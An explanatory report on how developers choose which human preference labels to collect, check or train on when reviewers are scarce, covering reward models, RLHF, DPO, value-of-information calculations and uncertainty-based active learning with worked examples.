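# Choosing which human feedback an AI system should learn from when reviewers are scarce

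## How AI systems learn from human judgments, and where reviewers run short

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgments. People compare, rate or correct a model's answers, and the developers use the results to adjust the model toward the kind of answers people prefer. An assistant with many users produces far more answers than anyone can read carefully, and it often receives more feedback than its developers can review. Someone therefore has to choose which answers people should judge and which existing judgments the model should learn from. Making that choice is a technical subject that draws on statistics and machine learning.

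In this report, a reviewer is a person whose judgment developers use to train a system or to check its training data. A label is one recorded judgment, such as "answer A is better than answer B".

Developers depend on labels because nobody has written a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that one practical reason to ask people to compare answers is that they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

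### From one comparison to a changed model

In one prompt from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Answer A acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick run-through and a couple of points to remember, and then recommends rest. Answer B tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. We assume that the model being trained, called the policy, produced both answers.

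A reviewer reads two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and picks A. In many labelling interfaces, the reviewer also rates how much better the chosen answer is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. The developers in that work then dropped the strength of the preference and kept only which answer won, as others have done. The resulting label, which records only which answer is better, is called a preference comparison. Picking A does not mean that A is correct. Both answers may be poor, or both fine, and a model can still learn from the difference.

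To use the comparison, developers need a rule that connects a choice with a number for each answer. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which people also use to estimate the strength of sports teams from match results. It gives each answer a score, r, and makes the chance that a reviewer prefers A depend only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a reviewer picks A is 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change this prediction, so a score has meaning only relative to another score. The reward gap is the difference in quality between the two answers, whether real or predicted.

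*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats the formula as a rough local approximation to a complicated process. The single number represents whatever the reviewer paid attention to in the answers shown, such as accuracy, warmth or length.

The scores come from a reward model, which developers train on labels to predict how good people would find an answer. They usually start from a language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number. For each comparison in the data, the reward model scores both answers, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability for the reviewer's choice. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability. This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the difference in scores as its input.

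Each adjustment to the model is larger when the label is more surprising. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reviewer's choice. If the model gave A a 73% probability and the reviewer picks A, the loss is about 0.31. If the reviewer picks B, the loss is about 1.31, and the push on the gap between the two scores is nearly three times as strong. But labels made by a slip of the mouse are often surprising too, and this causes much of the difficulty in choosing labels.

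Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train the policy, the model that generates answers. The version OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT has three stages. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. In the third stage, the policy generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

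So the reviewer's choice about the nervous speaker affects the assistant indirectly. It nudged the reward model towards higher scores for warm replies to anxious people, and the policy moves towards such replies even on prompts no reviewer saw. The method is practical because a few judgments can shape behaviour in many situations, but mistakes spread in the same way. If reviewers tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores and the policy will become long-winded. Developers keep the policy close to its starting point during training because the reward model only approximates what people want.

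Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap between the probabilities the policy gives to the chosen and rejected answers, measuring both against the model from which training began. These relative probabilities serve as the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO is simpler than RLHF, and open projects adopted it widely from late 2023. It needs good comparisons just as much as RLHF does, but a developer who wants to rank candidate comparisons by predicted quality must either train a reward model anyway or use the policy's own probabilities.

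### Fixed datasets and online training

Developers can collect all their labels first and then train on that fixed dataset. In online training, as this report uses the term, people keep labeling new answers from the current policy as it changes. RLHF with a fixed set of labels is not online in this sense, even though the policy writes new answers throughout training, because only the reward model scores those answers.

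The case for online training is that different models write different kinds of answers. As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones reviewers compared, and the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its data. Lambert reports that labels on answers from the current model, or a closely related one, work better than public datasets that pool answers from many models, but he says the need for such labels "is not well documented". Much of the support comes from what developers do. Meta, for example, gathered comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

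Commercial practice tends to fall between the two. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Ranking the candidates for labeling once may be enough for a fixed dataset, but in online training the ranking becomes outdated as the policy changes. A comparison that would have been very useful for training last month's policy may involve two answers that the current policy would never give.

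### What a careful judgment costs

Expert judgments are expensive. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce and grade training data, claimed an average of $86 an hour on its website in January 2026. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’*, found listings there from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. These are advertised rates and a company's own average, so they are a better guide to the scale of the cost than to the price of a typical label.

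Time per judgment is harder to estimate, because companies publish little about how they collect preference data. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI systems, describes one Mercor project where several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging an answer. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. A single comparison is much less work. Choosing between two replies to a nervous speaker might take a minute or two, while a lawyer comparing two draft briefs has to read both and check the cases they cite.

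If a careful judgment takes fifteen minutes, it costs about $21.50 in pay alone at Mercor's claimed average and $100 at the attorneys' rate. Ten thousand judgments would take 2,500 hours and cost $215,000 at the average rate. A company could pay that once for an important dataset, but few could pay it every day.

Buyers also cannot get judgments at short notice, whatever they pay, because vendors have a limited number of qualified people. Lambert notes that buyers must book work in fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Even a small contract costs about $500,000, and buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. Reviewers' preferences may also shift as they label one item after another, and hiring more people for longer hours would not fix that.

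*ActiveUltraFeedback*, a research project on choosing which answers to compare, identifies the same bottleneck and describes it as worst in expert fields and areas with little data. It adds that existing methods often spend a limited budget on comparisons that provide little useful information. Many developers hand some of the work to an AI rater, a model that produces labels in place of a human reviewer or alongside one. According to Lambert, people remain essential where models reach the limit of their abilities and where someone has to establish the right answer; these judgments tend to be expensive.

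### Three decisions that look alike

Imagine an assistant that receives 10,000 pieces of feedback a day: thumbs up or down from users, corrections, and choices between two answers shown side by side. Its developers employ reviewers who can carefully examine 200 items a day, or 2% of the total. At fifteen minutes per item, this takes 50 hours, roughly a full day's work for six or seven people.

Filling the 200 places at random is the obvious method and has merits, but it doesn't account for how important each item is. If 100 of the 10,000 items concern a dangerous error in medical advice, a random draw will include about two of them on an average day. To do better, the developers need a selection rule, which is a formula for scoring candidate items and choosing which ones people label or review. What the formula should measure depends on which of three decisions the developers are making.

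One decision is which question to ask next. No label exists yet, so the developers pick a prompt and two answers, and a reviewer chooses between them. Since the developers cannot know that choice in advance, they have to consider what the model would learn from each possible reply and weigh it by how likely that reply is.

Choosing which feedback to learn from is a separate decision, made after the feedback has arrived. The developers can see each label, and often who gave it and in what circumstances. Learning from an item takes no reviewer time but could harm the model, so the developers can include it, leave it out or give it less weight. They make this choice for all 10,000 items, including the 9,800 that no reviewer will open.

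Another choice is which labels to check again. Having a second person judge an already labeled item uses one of the 200 places. This helps only if the new judgment could overturn the old one and the change would affect the model.

People confuse these decisions because the same number can look relevant to all of them. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a 95% chance of winning a comparison, and a user picks B. The loss is about 3, which is high enough to make the label a strong candidate for checking. Whether to learn from it is much less clear. The label may be evidence that the reward model is wrong about a whole class of prompts, which would make it very useful for training, or the user may have pressed the wrong button. A rule that requests labels for pairs with predictions near 50% would have skipped this pair. A developer who uses a rule built for one of these decisions to make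 another can easily end up training on the worst labels.

Asking and checking also use up the same 200 places. To divide the places sensibly, the developers need a common measure of what a judgment is worth. Decision theorists call this measure the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in later decisions from obtaining one more label.

Of the three, asking has the longest research history, under the name active learning: the learner chooses which items people label, whereas in ordinary training it takes whatever labels it gets. Early work focused on classification, which means sorting items into fixed classes, such as pictures of humans and pictures of animals. Unlabelled pictures were plentiful and labels cost money, so researchers trained a model on a small labelled set and used it to score every remaining picture by how uncertain its prediction was. They sent the least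 certain pictures to a person, added the new labels, retrained the model and repeated the process. Statisticians had already worked on a similar problem, how to choose which experiments to run, under the name optimal experimental design. The learner may rank a whole pool of items at once, as the example's developers could do with each day's 10,000, or it may decide on each item as it arrives, with fewer others to compare it against.

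The method has to be adapted for preference comparisons. Each comparison needs a prompt and two answers rather than a single picture, and the policy can always generate more answers, so there is no natural limit on the number of possible comparisons. Textbook classification also assumes that the person who supplies the label is right, but two careful reviewers can disagree about the replies to the nervous speaker without either being mistaken.

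## What one more human judgment is worth

A label is worth a reviewer's time only if it could change a later decision. The value of information puts a number on this:

value of information = expected result of deciding after seeing the label − expected result of deciding now

To calculate the first term, developers find the best decision after each possible label and average the results, weighted by how likely each label is.

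### A choice between two styles

Suppose an assistant must choose one style for replying to nervous people, either A (warm) or B (brisk). It scores 1 if it picks the better style and 0 otherwise. Based on earlier labels, it estimates a 60% chance that A is better, so choosing A now gives an expected score of 0.60.

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time, whichever style is better, could now give a judgment. There are four possible outcomes:

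- A is better and the reviewer picks A: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- A is better and the reviewer picks B: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- B is better and the reviewer picks B: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- B is better and the reviewer picks A: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

If the reviewer picks A, the belief in A rises to 0.48/0.56, or 86%, and the assistant stays with A. If the reviewer picks B, the belief in A falls to 0.12/0.44, or 27%, and the assistant switches to B. The assistant therefore chooses the better style whenever the reviewer is right, which happens with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. The label is worth 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

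If the assistant instead starts with a 90% belief in A, a vote for B from the same reviewer lowers that belief to 0.18/0.26, or 69%, which still favours A. The assistant chooses A whatever the reviewer says, so its expected score stays at 0.90 and the label is worth nothing.

A weak reviewer has the same effect. If the assistant is 60% confident in A and the reviewer is right 55% of the time, a vote for B lowers that confidence to 0.27/0.49, or 55%. The assistant still keeps A, so it scores 0.60 with or without the label.

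| Belief that A is better | Reviewer is right | Chance that choosing A is wrong | Information gain (bits) | Score now | Score with label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 60% | 55% | 40% | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

In this simple setting, a label's value can be calculated more easily as the reviewer's accuracy minus the assistant's confidence, or zero if the assistant's confidence is higher. This works because the assistant's expected accuracy equals the reviewer's accuracy if it follows the reviewer, and its own confidence if it doesn't.

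### Uncertainty, error and importance

Information gain is the expected reduction in a model's uncertainty from one more label. The table gives it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. All three labels provide some information, but only one has any value. At a 90% belief, the reviewer's answer changes how sure the assistant is but not which choice it makes.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a value-based rule for deciding when a language-model assistant should ask a clarifying question before it answers. Their assistant keeps a short list of guesses about what the user wants. For each possible question, it simulates the user's reply, updates the guesses and estimates how much its answer would improve. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On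 ambiguous factual queries, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, two rules based on reducing uncertainty produced answers of about the same quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, the value-based assistant asked fewer questions, since the corrections would supply much of the same information. A language model simulated the users, so the reduction in questions could differ with real people.

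The chance that the model is wrong is also a poor measure of a label's value. That chance is 40% in two rows of the table, but the label is worth 0.20 in one and nothing in the other. A developer who sends reviewers the answers a model is least sure about assumes that the reviewers know better than the model.

A question's importance raises the value of a label only if the label could change the decision. Suppose the question concerns drug doses and a correct choice counts for 100 points instead of 1. If we are already 90% sure that A is better, a label from a reviewer who is right 80% of the time is still worth nothing, because we would choose A whatever the reviewer said. The label can become useful if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose wrongly choosing A loses 10 points and wrongly choosing B loses 1. At the same 90% belief, choosing A loses an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 points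 and choosing B loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so we would choose B without a label. The reviewer would wrongly choose A 2% of the time and wrongly choose B 18% of the time. Following the reviewer therefore loses an average of 0.02 × 10 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.38 points, which is 0.52 fewer than choosing B.

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing questions by their general importance can be worse than asking none. It tested an agent on simulated users with hidden preferences about travel, shopping and scheduling. The agent could ask about these preferences, but asking reduced its score. When a language model ranked which unknown facts were most worth knowing, the agent asked 11 questions on average and finished with a net score of 5.63 over ten tasks. An agent that asked nothing scored 6.29. The questions sounded important, but about three-quarters of them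 made no difference to any task.

### Future answers and minutes of review

The assistant will use its chosen style many times, while the reviewer judges it once. To compare items, developers can multiply the value in one case by the number of future cases it affects, then divide by the minutes of review:

value per minute = value per case × future cases affected ÷ minutes of review

If the style choice affects 500 answers and takes five minutes to judge, the label is worth 0.20 × 500 / 5 = 20 points a minute. A comparison of two legal drafts might be worth 0.30 per case but affect only 40 cases and take 15 minutes, or 0.8 points a minute. Even if each legal case counts ten times as much, the style question should still be reviewed first. Where reviewers' pay varies a lot, it is better to divide by dollars than by minutes.

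An agent that ignores future tasks can miss questions worth asking. In an example from Wang and colleagues, asking about a preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing it improves each task that uses it by 0.05. An agent that counts only the current task will never ask, even if the preference comes up four times, for a total gain of 0.20. Of the preferences in their simulation that the agent was able to ask about and that were worth learning over 20 tasks, 34% were of this kind. The agent learned 5% of them under a rule that counted only the current task and 80% under one that counted reuse.

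However, asking more questions did not always mean asking more useful ones. A reference method that knew the hidden answers and the future tasks acquired only 45% of these preferences but gained more from them. Across all 180 test users, counting reuse raised the net score over ten tasks from 6.66 to 6.76, but this small advantage fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

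The choice of reviewer belongs in the same calculation. In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) objected that active learning usually assumes a single source of labels that is never wrong, always answers and is insensitive to cost. Proactive learning drops these assumptions and chooses the item and the reviewer together. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time and needs 15 minutes for the style question, while the ordinary reviewer is right 80% of the time and needs five. When the system is 60% confident, the ordinary reviewer adds 20 points a minute and the expert about 12. When it is 90% confident, the ordinary reviewer adds nothing and the expert adds 1.7. The expert's time is therefore better spent where the system is already fairly confident and an ordinary reviewer's answer could not change the system's choice, provided enough cases depend on the result.

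The cost of a question also depends on its form. *QUIVER* (2026), a method for learning a decision-maker's priorities, chooses between simple comparisons and questions that ask the person to adjust one objective. An adjustment costs about 15% more, so the method selects one only when its estimated information gain is at least 15% higher. Dividing information gain by cost is sensible, but a low-cost question can still provide information that affects no decision.

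### From medical decisions to reward learning

In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate the value of information; Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* appeared in 1966. They usually applied the method to unknown facts about the world, such as the result of a test. Researchers later applied it to uncertainty about what people want.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, did this for prenatal testing. A pregnant woman could choose between two tests for chromosomal abnormalities or have neither. Both tests raised the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one was more accurate and available earlier. The best choice depended heavily on how she felt about the possible outcomes. The model had 108 of them, and asking her about every one would have taken hours.

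Their system started with a probability distribution over women's utilities, meaning how good each outcome would be for them, from 0 to 1. It estimated this distribution from 51 women in an earlier study. Each question asked a woman to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Her answer showed whether her utility for the certain outcome was above or below the gamble's chance of the best outcome. For each question, the system found the best medical plan after either answer, averaged those plans' expected utilities and subtracted the expected utility of the current best plan. It asked the question with the largest difference and stopped when the expected loss from its recommendation fell below a threshold.

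The researchers proved that, for any outcome, the most valuable question is at a point where two plans are equally good, so the system can ignore all other points. As in the style example, a judgment matters only near a change of decision. In tests on the recorded utilities, the system needed two to four questions on average with a loose threshold, and the average loss was at most 0.04, though the worst single loss was 0.28. With a stricter threshold, it needed six to nine questions on average, and the average loss was at most 0.015. The system could give many people good advice without learning most of their preferences.

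Reward learning has the same problem on a larger scale. A reward model can have many uncertainties that make no difference to the policy trained on it. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes make sense in the time the robot has. It would collect the cherry on both and the pear on neither, so it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. If it tried to learn the whole reward function, it would ask about all four.

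Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning, has three steps:

1. It draws several plausible reward functions from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for each.
2. It selects the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question that should reveal most about that difference.

This still uses information gain, but the information concerns a choice between policies, which brings it closer to the value of information.

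In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, the policy trained with this method scored 2.4 points below the best possible policy. The gap was 11.8 points with random questions and 13.3 with questions chosen to learn the reward itself. The reward model behind the better policy was not necessarily more accurate overall.

The results were less consistent on standard simulated movement tasks with neural-network reward models. The method learned faster on average but did worse than random selection in a few environments. In the corridor tests, it took up to 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. All the feedback came from a known reward function, not from people.

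Lindner and colleagues also warn that a method designed to find a good policy in one environment may not produce a reward model that works elsewhere. This matters for an assistant because developers use one reward model across many kinds of prompts and may reuse it to train later policies, so a question that doesn't affect the current policy might still affect a later one. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which deals with learning from expert demonstrations, uses one selection rule for finding a reliable policy and another for cases where the reward function is itself of interest, as in studies of human preferences.

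### Why developers have to approximate

To compute the exact value of one comparison, developers would have to suppose the reviewer picks answer A, retrain the reward model, train a new policy with it and measure the quality of that policy's answers. They would repeat the process for answer B. With 10,000 candidate comparisons, they would need 20,000 rounds of training to choose a single comparison.

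Lindner and colleagues compared their method with an older one that recalculates the policy for each possible answer, but the older method took too much computation to run in the corridor tests, even though these were small simulations. Developers therefore use rougher measures, such as uncertainty or expected information gain, or they simulate the effect of an answer without retraining. Rough estimates may be good enough for ranking. In *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, Tolpin and Shimony (2010) found that cruder estimates saved a great deal of computation and made the final decision only slightly worse, though in a much simpler problem than training a language model.

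Most methods also calculate the value of one label as if no others would follow. Chajewska and colleagues did this because they considered it "intractable" to calculate the value of all possible sequences of questions. Ignoring later labels can make a useful label look worthless. If the belief in A is 90%, one vote from an 80% reviewer is worth nothing, but two independent votes for B would lower that belief to 36% and change the choice to B. A pair of votes is worth 0.1 × 0.64 − 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.028, and three votes are worth 0.044.

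*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) suggests a remedy for this pattern, which is to calculate each candidate's average value per measurement for different numbers of repeated measurements and use the highest average. In the style example, the average is highest at three votes, at about 0.015 per vote. If answers come back one at a time, the developers can do better by asking for a second vote only when the first favours B. This gives them the full 0.028 for an average of 1.26 votes, or about 0.022 per vote.

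Statisticians call the one-step value the knowledge gradient. A rule based on it can get stuck, because once no single label can change any decision, every item scores zero and the rule has no basis for choosing between them. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) shows that the basic version may fail to label every item correctly even with an unlimited budget. Breaking ties at random solves this but often makes the rule behave much like uniform sampling. The paper's alternative scores each item by the better of its two possible results instead of their average. This rule eventually reaches the correct labels, and it performed better in the paper's tests.

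The labels that are worth most individually may not form the best batch. Suppose two questions about the style choice are each worth 0.20 alone, and a question on another subject is worth 0.10. Asking both style questions raises the score from 0.60 to 0.832, so the second adds only 0.032. Ranking questions by their individual worth would select both style questions, for a total gain of 0.232, even though one style question plus the unrelated question would gain 0.30.

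Wang and colleagues handle overlap by choosing one question at a time and recalculating the value of the remaining questions after each answer. But a developer who sends a vendor a week's worth of comparisons has to allow for overlap before any answers arrive. Spreading questions as widely as possible can also be a mistake. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* considers how to find the best of many options with a limited number of measurements. When the options look identical at the start, it is often better to ignore some completely and measure the rest properly, because measurements spread too thinly may not change any decision.

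### When the goal or the beliefs are wrong

The formula faces a serious objection when applied to a general assistant. It requires a score for each result and a probability for each possibility, but developers have no agreed score for a good answer, and possibilities that a model rates 90% likely may not turn out true nine times in ten.

Not knowing a person's exact goal is manageable in principle. Chajewska and colleagues did not know what any particular patient wanted, so they averaged over the possibilities. But they had records from women facing the same decision, and such records would be hard to assemble for everything people ask an assistant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant could not see the user's true goal, so they used a language model to score possible answers.

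If developers use the reward model they are training to measure improvement, the calculation becomes circular. For example, if the reward model has learned to favour long answers, a label that taught it to prefer a short, correct answer would lead to a policy that the current reward model scores lower, so the label would seem harmful because it corrects a mistake. Careful human judgments that developers keep out of training are a better standard, though they also take reviewer time.

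Wrong probabilities can do as much damage. If the assistant is 90% confident in a group of choices but right in only 60% of them, it calculates that the 80% reviewer is worth nothing, when the true value is 0.20 per choice. The opposite mistake can make a label harmful. If the assistant is right 90% of the time but estimates 60%, it will follow the reviewer and its score will fall from 0.90 to 0.80. A free label is guaranteed not to lower the expected score only if the assistant's probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often things turn out to be true. The assistant then ignores the label whenever ignoring it is better. Developers who rely on the formula should have reviewers check some items it scores at zero, or overconfident estimates will go unexamined.

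The model of how people choose may be wrong as well. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, so it doesn't allow people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, though real preferences sometimes go in such circles. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) adds a correction for this kind of error when using comparisons to choose the best AI model for each prompt. The paper measures how far the chosen models fall short of the best available choices, and its method needed fewer comparisons than uniform sampling.

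Developers can also choose questions without estimating how probable different preferences are. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, choose questions to reduce the largest loss that a decision could cause under any preferences consistent with the answers so far. This protects people whose preferences are unusual, but a far-fetched possibility can take up as many questions as a likely one.

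## Uncertainty that a judgment can reduce

The simplest substitute for the value of a label is uncertainty sampling, in which the system asks for labels on the items it predicts least confidently. Developers usually measure this with one of three scores:

- least confidence, which is one minus the probability of the most likely label
- smallest margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, with the smallest gaps first
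- entropy, which is the uncertainty of the whole prediction in bits

When a comparison has two possible labels, all three measures (margin, top probability and entropy) give the same ranking, with predictions nearest 50% at the top. The rankings can differ if reviewers may also answer "about equal". For example, a prediction of 50%, 50% and 0% has a smaller margin than one of 40%, 30% and 30%, but the second has a lower top probability and higher entropy (1.57 bits against 1).

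When a model gives answer A a probability p of winning, the entropy is:

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit at 50%, 0.84 bits at 73% and 0.29 bits at 95%.

### Why a 50% prediction is ambiguous

A reward model may give each of two answers a 50% chance of being preferred because they are equally good, or because it has seen too little data to tell which is better. More labels can remove reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from chance or from real disagreement between people.

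A single model's prediction of 50% doesn't show whether another human judgment would reduce the uncertainty. Developers can get a better idea from an ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task. The models should agree where the data settle a question, but they may make different predictions where data are missing.

Suppose ten reward models predict which answer a reviewer would prefer in each of two pairs. In the first pair, the answers are replies to the nervous speaker that differ by a few words, and all ten models give answer A a 50% chance. In the second, answer A recommends a specific medicine and answer B tells the user to see a doctor. Five models give A a 95% chance and five give it 5%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so uncertainty sampling treats them alike.

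The information gain separates them:

information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the nearly identical replies and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the medical pair. The reviewer's choice between the nearly identical replies fits every model equally well, so it gives no reason to trust one model over another. A vote for A in the medical pair raises the belief in the five models that favoured A from 50% to 95%.

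| Chance that ten models give A | Average | Total uncertainty (bits) | Average member's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five give 95%, five give 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Five give 55%, five give 45% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Nine give 95%, one gives 5% | 86% | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Uncertainty sampling would rank last the pair on which only one model disagrees with the rest, but the models should learn far more from a label on that pair than from a label on either near-tie.

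*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) named this rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Some researchers use simpler versions that only count votes. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2018) uses the share of models that disagree with the most popular label. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a score of p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that favour A. Both scores are the same whether two models give A probabilities of 95% and 5% or 55% and 45%, although the information gain is about a hundred times larger in the first case.

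Which uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on how developers model people's choices. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, follows the usual Bradley-Terry approach, which treats each answer's true score as fixed and attributes all randomness to the reviewer's choice. Other researchers let the score vary randomly, which pulls predictions towards 50% as the variation grows. Neither approach can distinguish a careless label from a difference in values between people.

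Like other rules based on information gain, BALD can favour labels that make no practical difference. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) attributes this to BALD's focus on the model's parameters, some of which hardly affect the predictions that developers need. To avoid such labels, developers have to specify which prompts the model will need to judge, and BALD has no way to use that information.

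### Early tests with games and robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots by having people compare one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour. They used ensemble disagreement to choose which pairs of clips people would compare. They trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels, then generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most.

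They called this "a crude approximation" and wrote that they would ideally choose questions by their expected value of information. When they replaced the rule with random selection, performance improved on some tasks. According to Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, the rule helped on around three-quarters of the tasks.

These comparisons used a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so they did not show how well the rule works when reviewers make mistakes. Three models also give a coarse measure. If we count only their votes, they either agree or split two to one, so every split looks equally informative.

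*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studied whether people could answer the questions that a robot chose. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would be an excellent question if they could tell the two speeds apart, because the answer would rule out half the possibilities.

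Volume removal, a popular method at the time, tended to choose such questions. It looked for the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score under this method. The method had worked in practice only because its search usually stopped at some other question before finding one of these.

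The researchers instead used information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering. This is the BALD formula, with each plausible reward function in place of an ensemble member. A question comparing two identical movements scores zero, and the best questions are those the person can answer confidently but whose answers the robot cannot predict.

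In simulations of four tasks, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal. Fifteen people then tried both methods in two simulated tasks, and 12 tried them with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

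The formula treats a question as easy when the two options have very different scores. This suits short robot movements better than long documents. One legal brief may be much better than another, but a reviewer might need an hour to find the flaw in the worse one. Bıyık and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain, and their robot stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

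### Estimating uncertainty in large models

Training several complete copies of a large language model takes a lot of compute, and the copies may be too similar. Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of reward models for summaries of Reddit posts, built from a language model with 417 million parameters. They gave each copy a new random final layer and trained it on its own random half of the comparisons. The system then chose 4,096 comparisons to learn from, each the best of 16 random candidates. Neither uncertainty sampling nor ensemble disagreement did significantly better than random selection.

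To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as correct, so that they could measure the error in the ensemble's predictions. The correlation between this error and disagreement among the ensemble's members was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too alike because they started from the same pretrained model, and thought that ensembles with thousands of members might do well enough. A team at Google DeepMind has since trained one with 100.

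An approach that takes less compute is to freeze one language model and train several small networks to turn its internal representation of an answer into a score. *RewardUQ* tested an ensemble of 20 such networks, as well as one with eight sets of small adjustments inside the language model. But if the shared representation doesn't distinguish a real legal citation from an invented one, the small networks can't either, and they may all agree on the wrong answer.

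Bayesian approximations estimate a range of plausible models without training each one separately. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats a prediction while randomly switching off different parts of a trained network. *RewardUQ* repeats each prediction 20 times. The spread of the results is used as the uncertainty estimate, though it depends partly on how much of the network the developers choose to switch off.

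Another method puts a single linear layer on the frozen model and calculates the uncertainty of an answer's score directly:

uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Here z is the list of numbers that represents the answer, and H summarises how the answers differed in each labelled pair. The uncertainty is low where labelled pairs have covered similar differences. To save computation, the version in *RewardUQ* leaves out some weights, so H depends only on which pairs people labelled, not on which answers they chose. Ten reviewers who agree would therefore reduce this measure by the same amount as ten who contradict one another.

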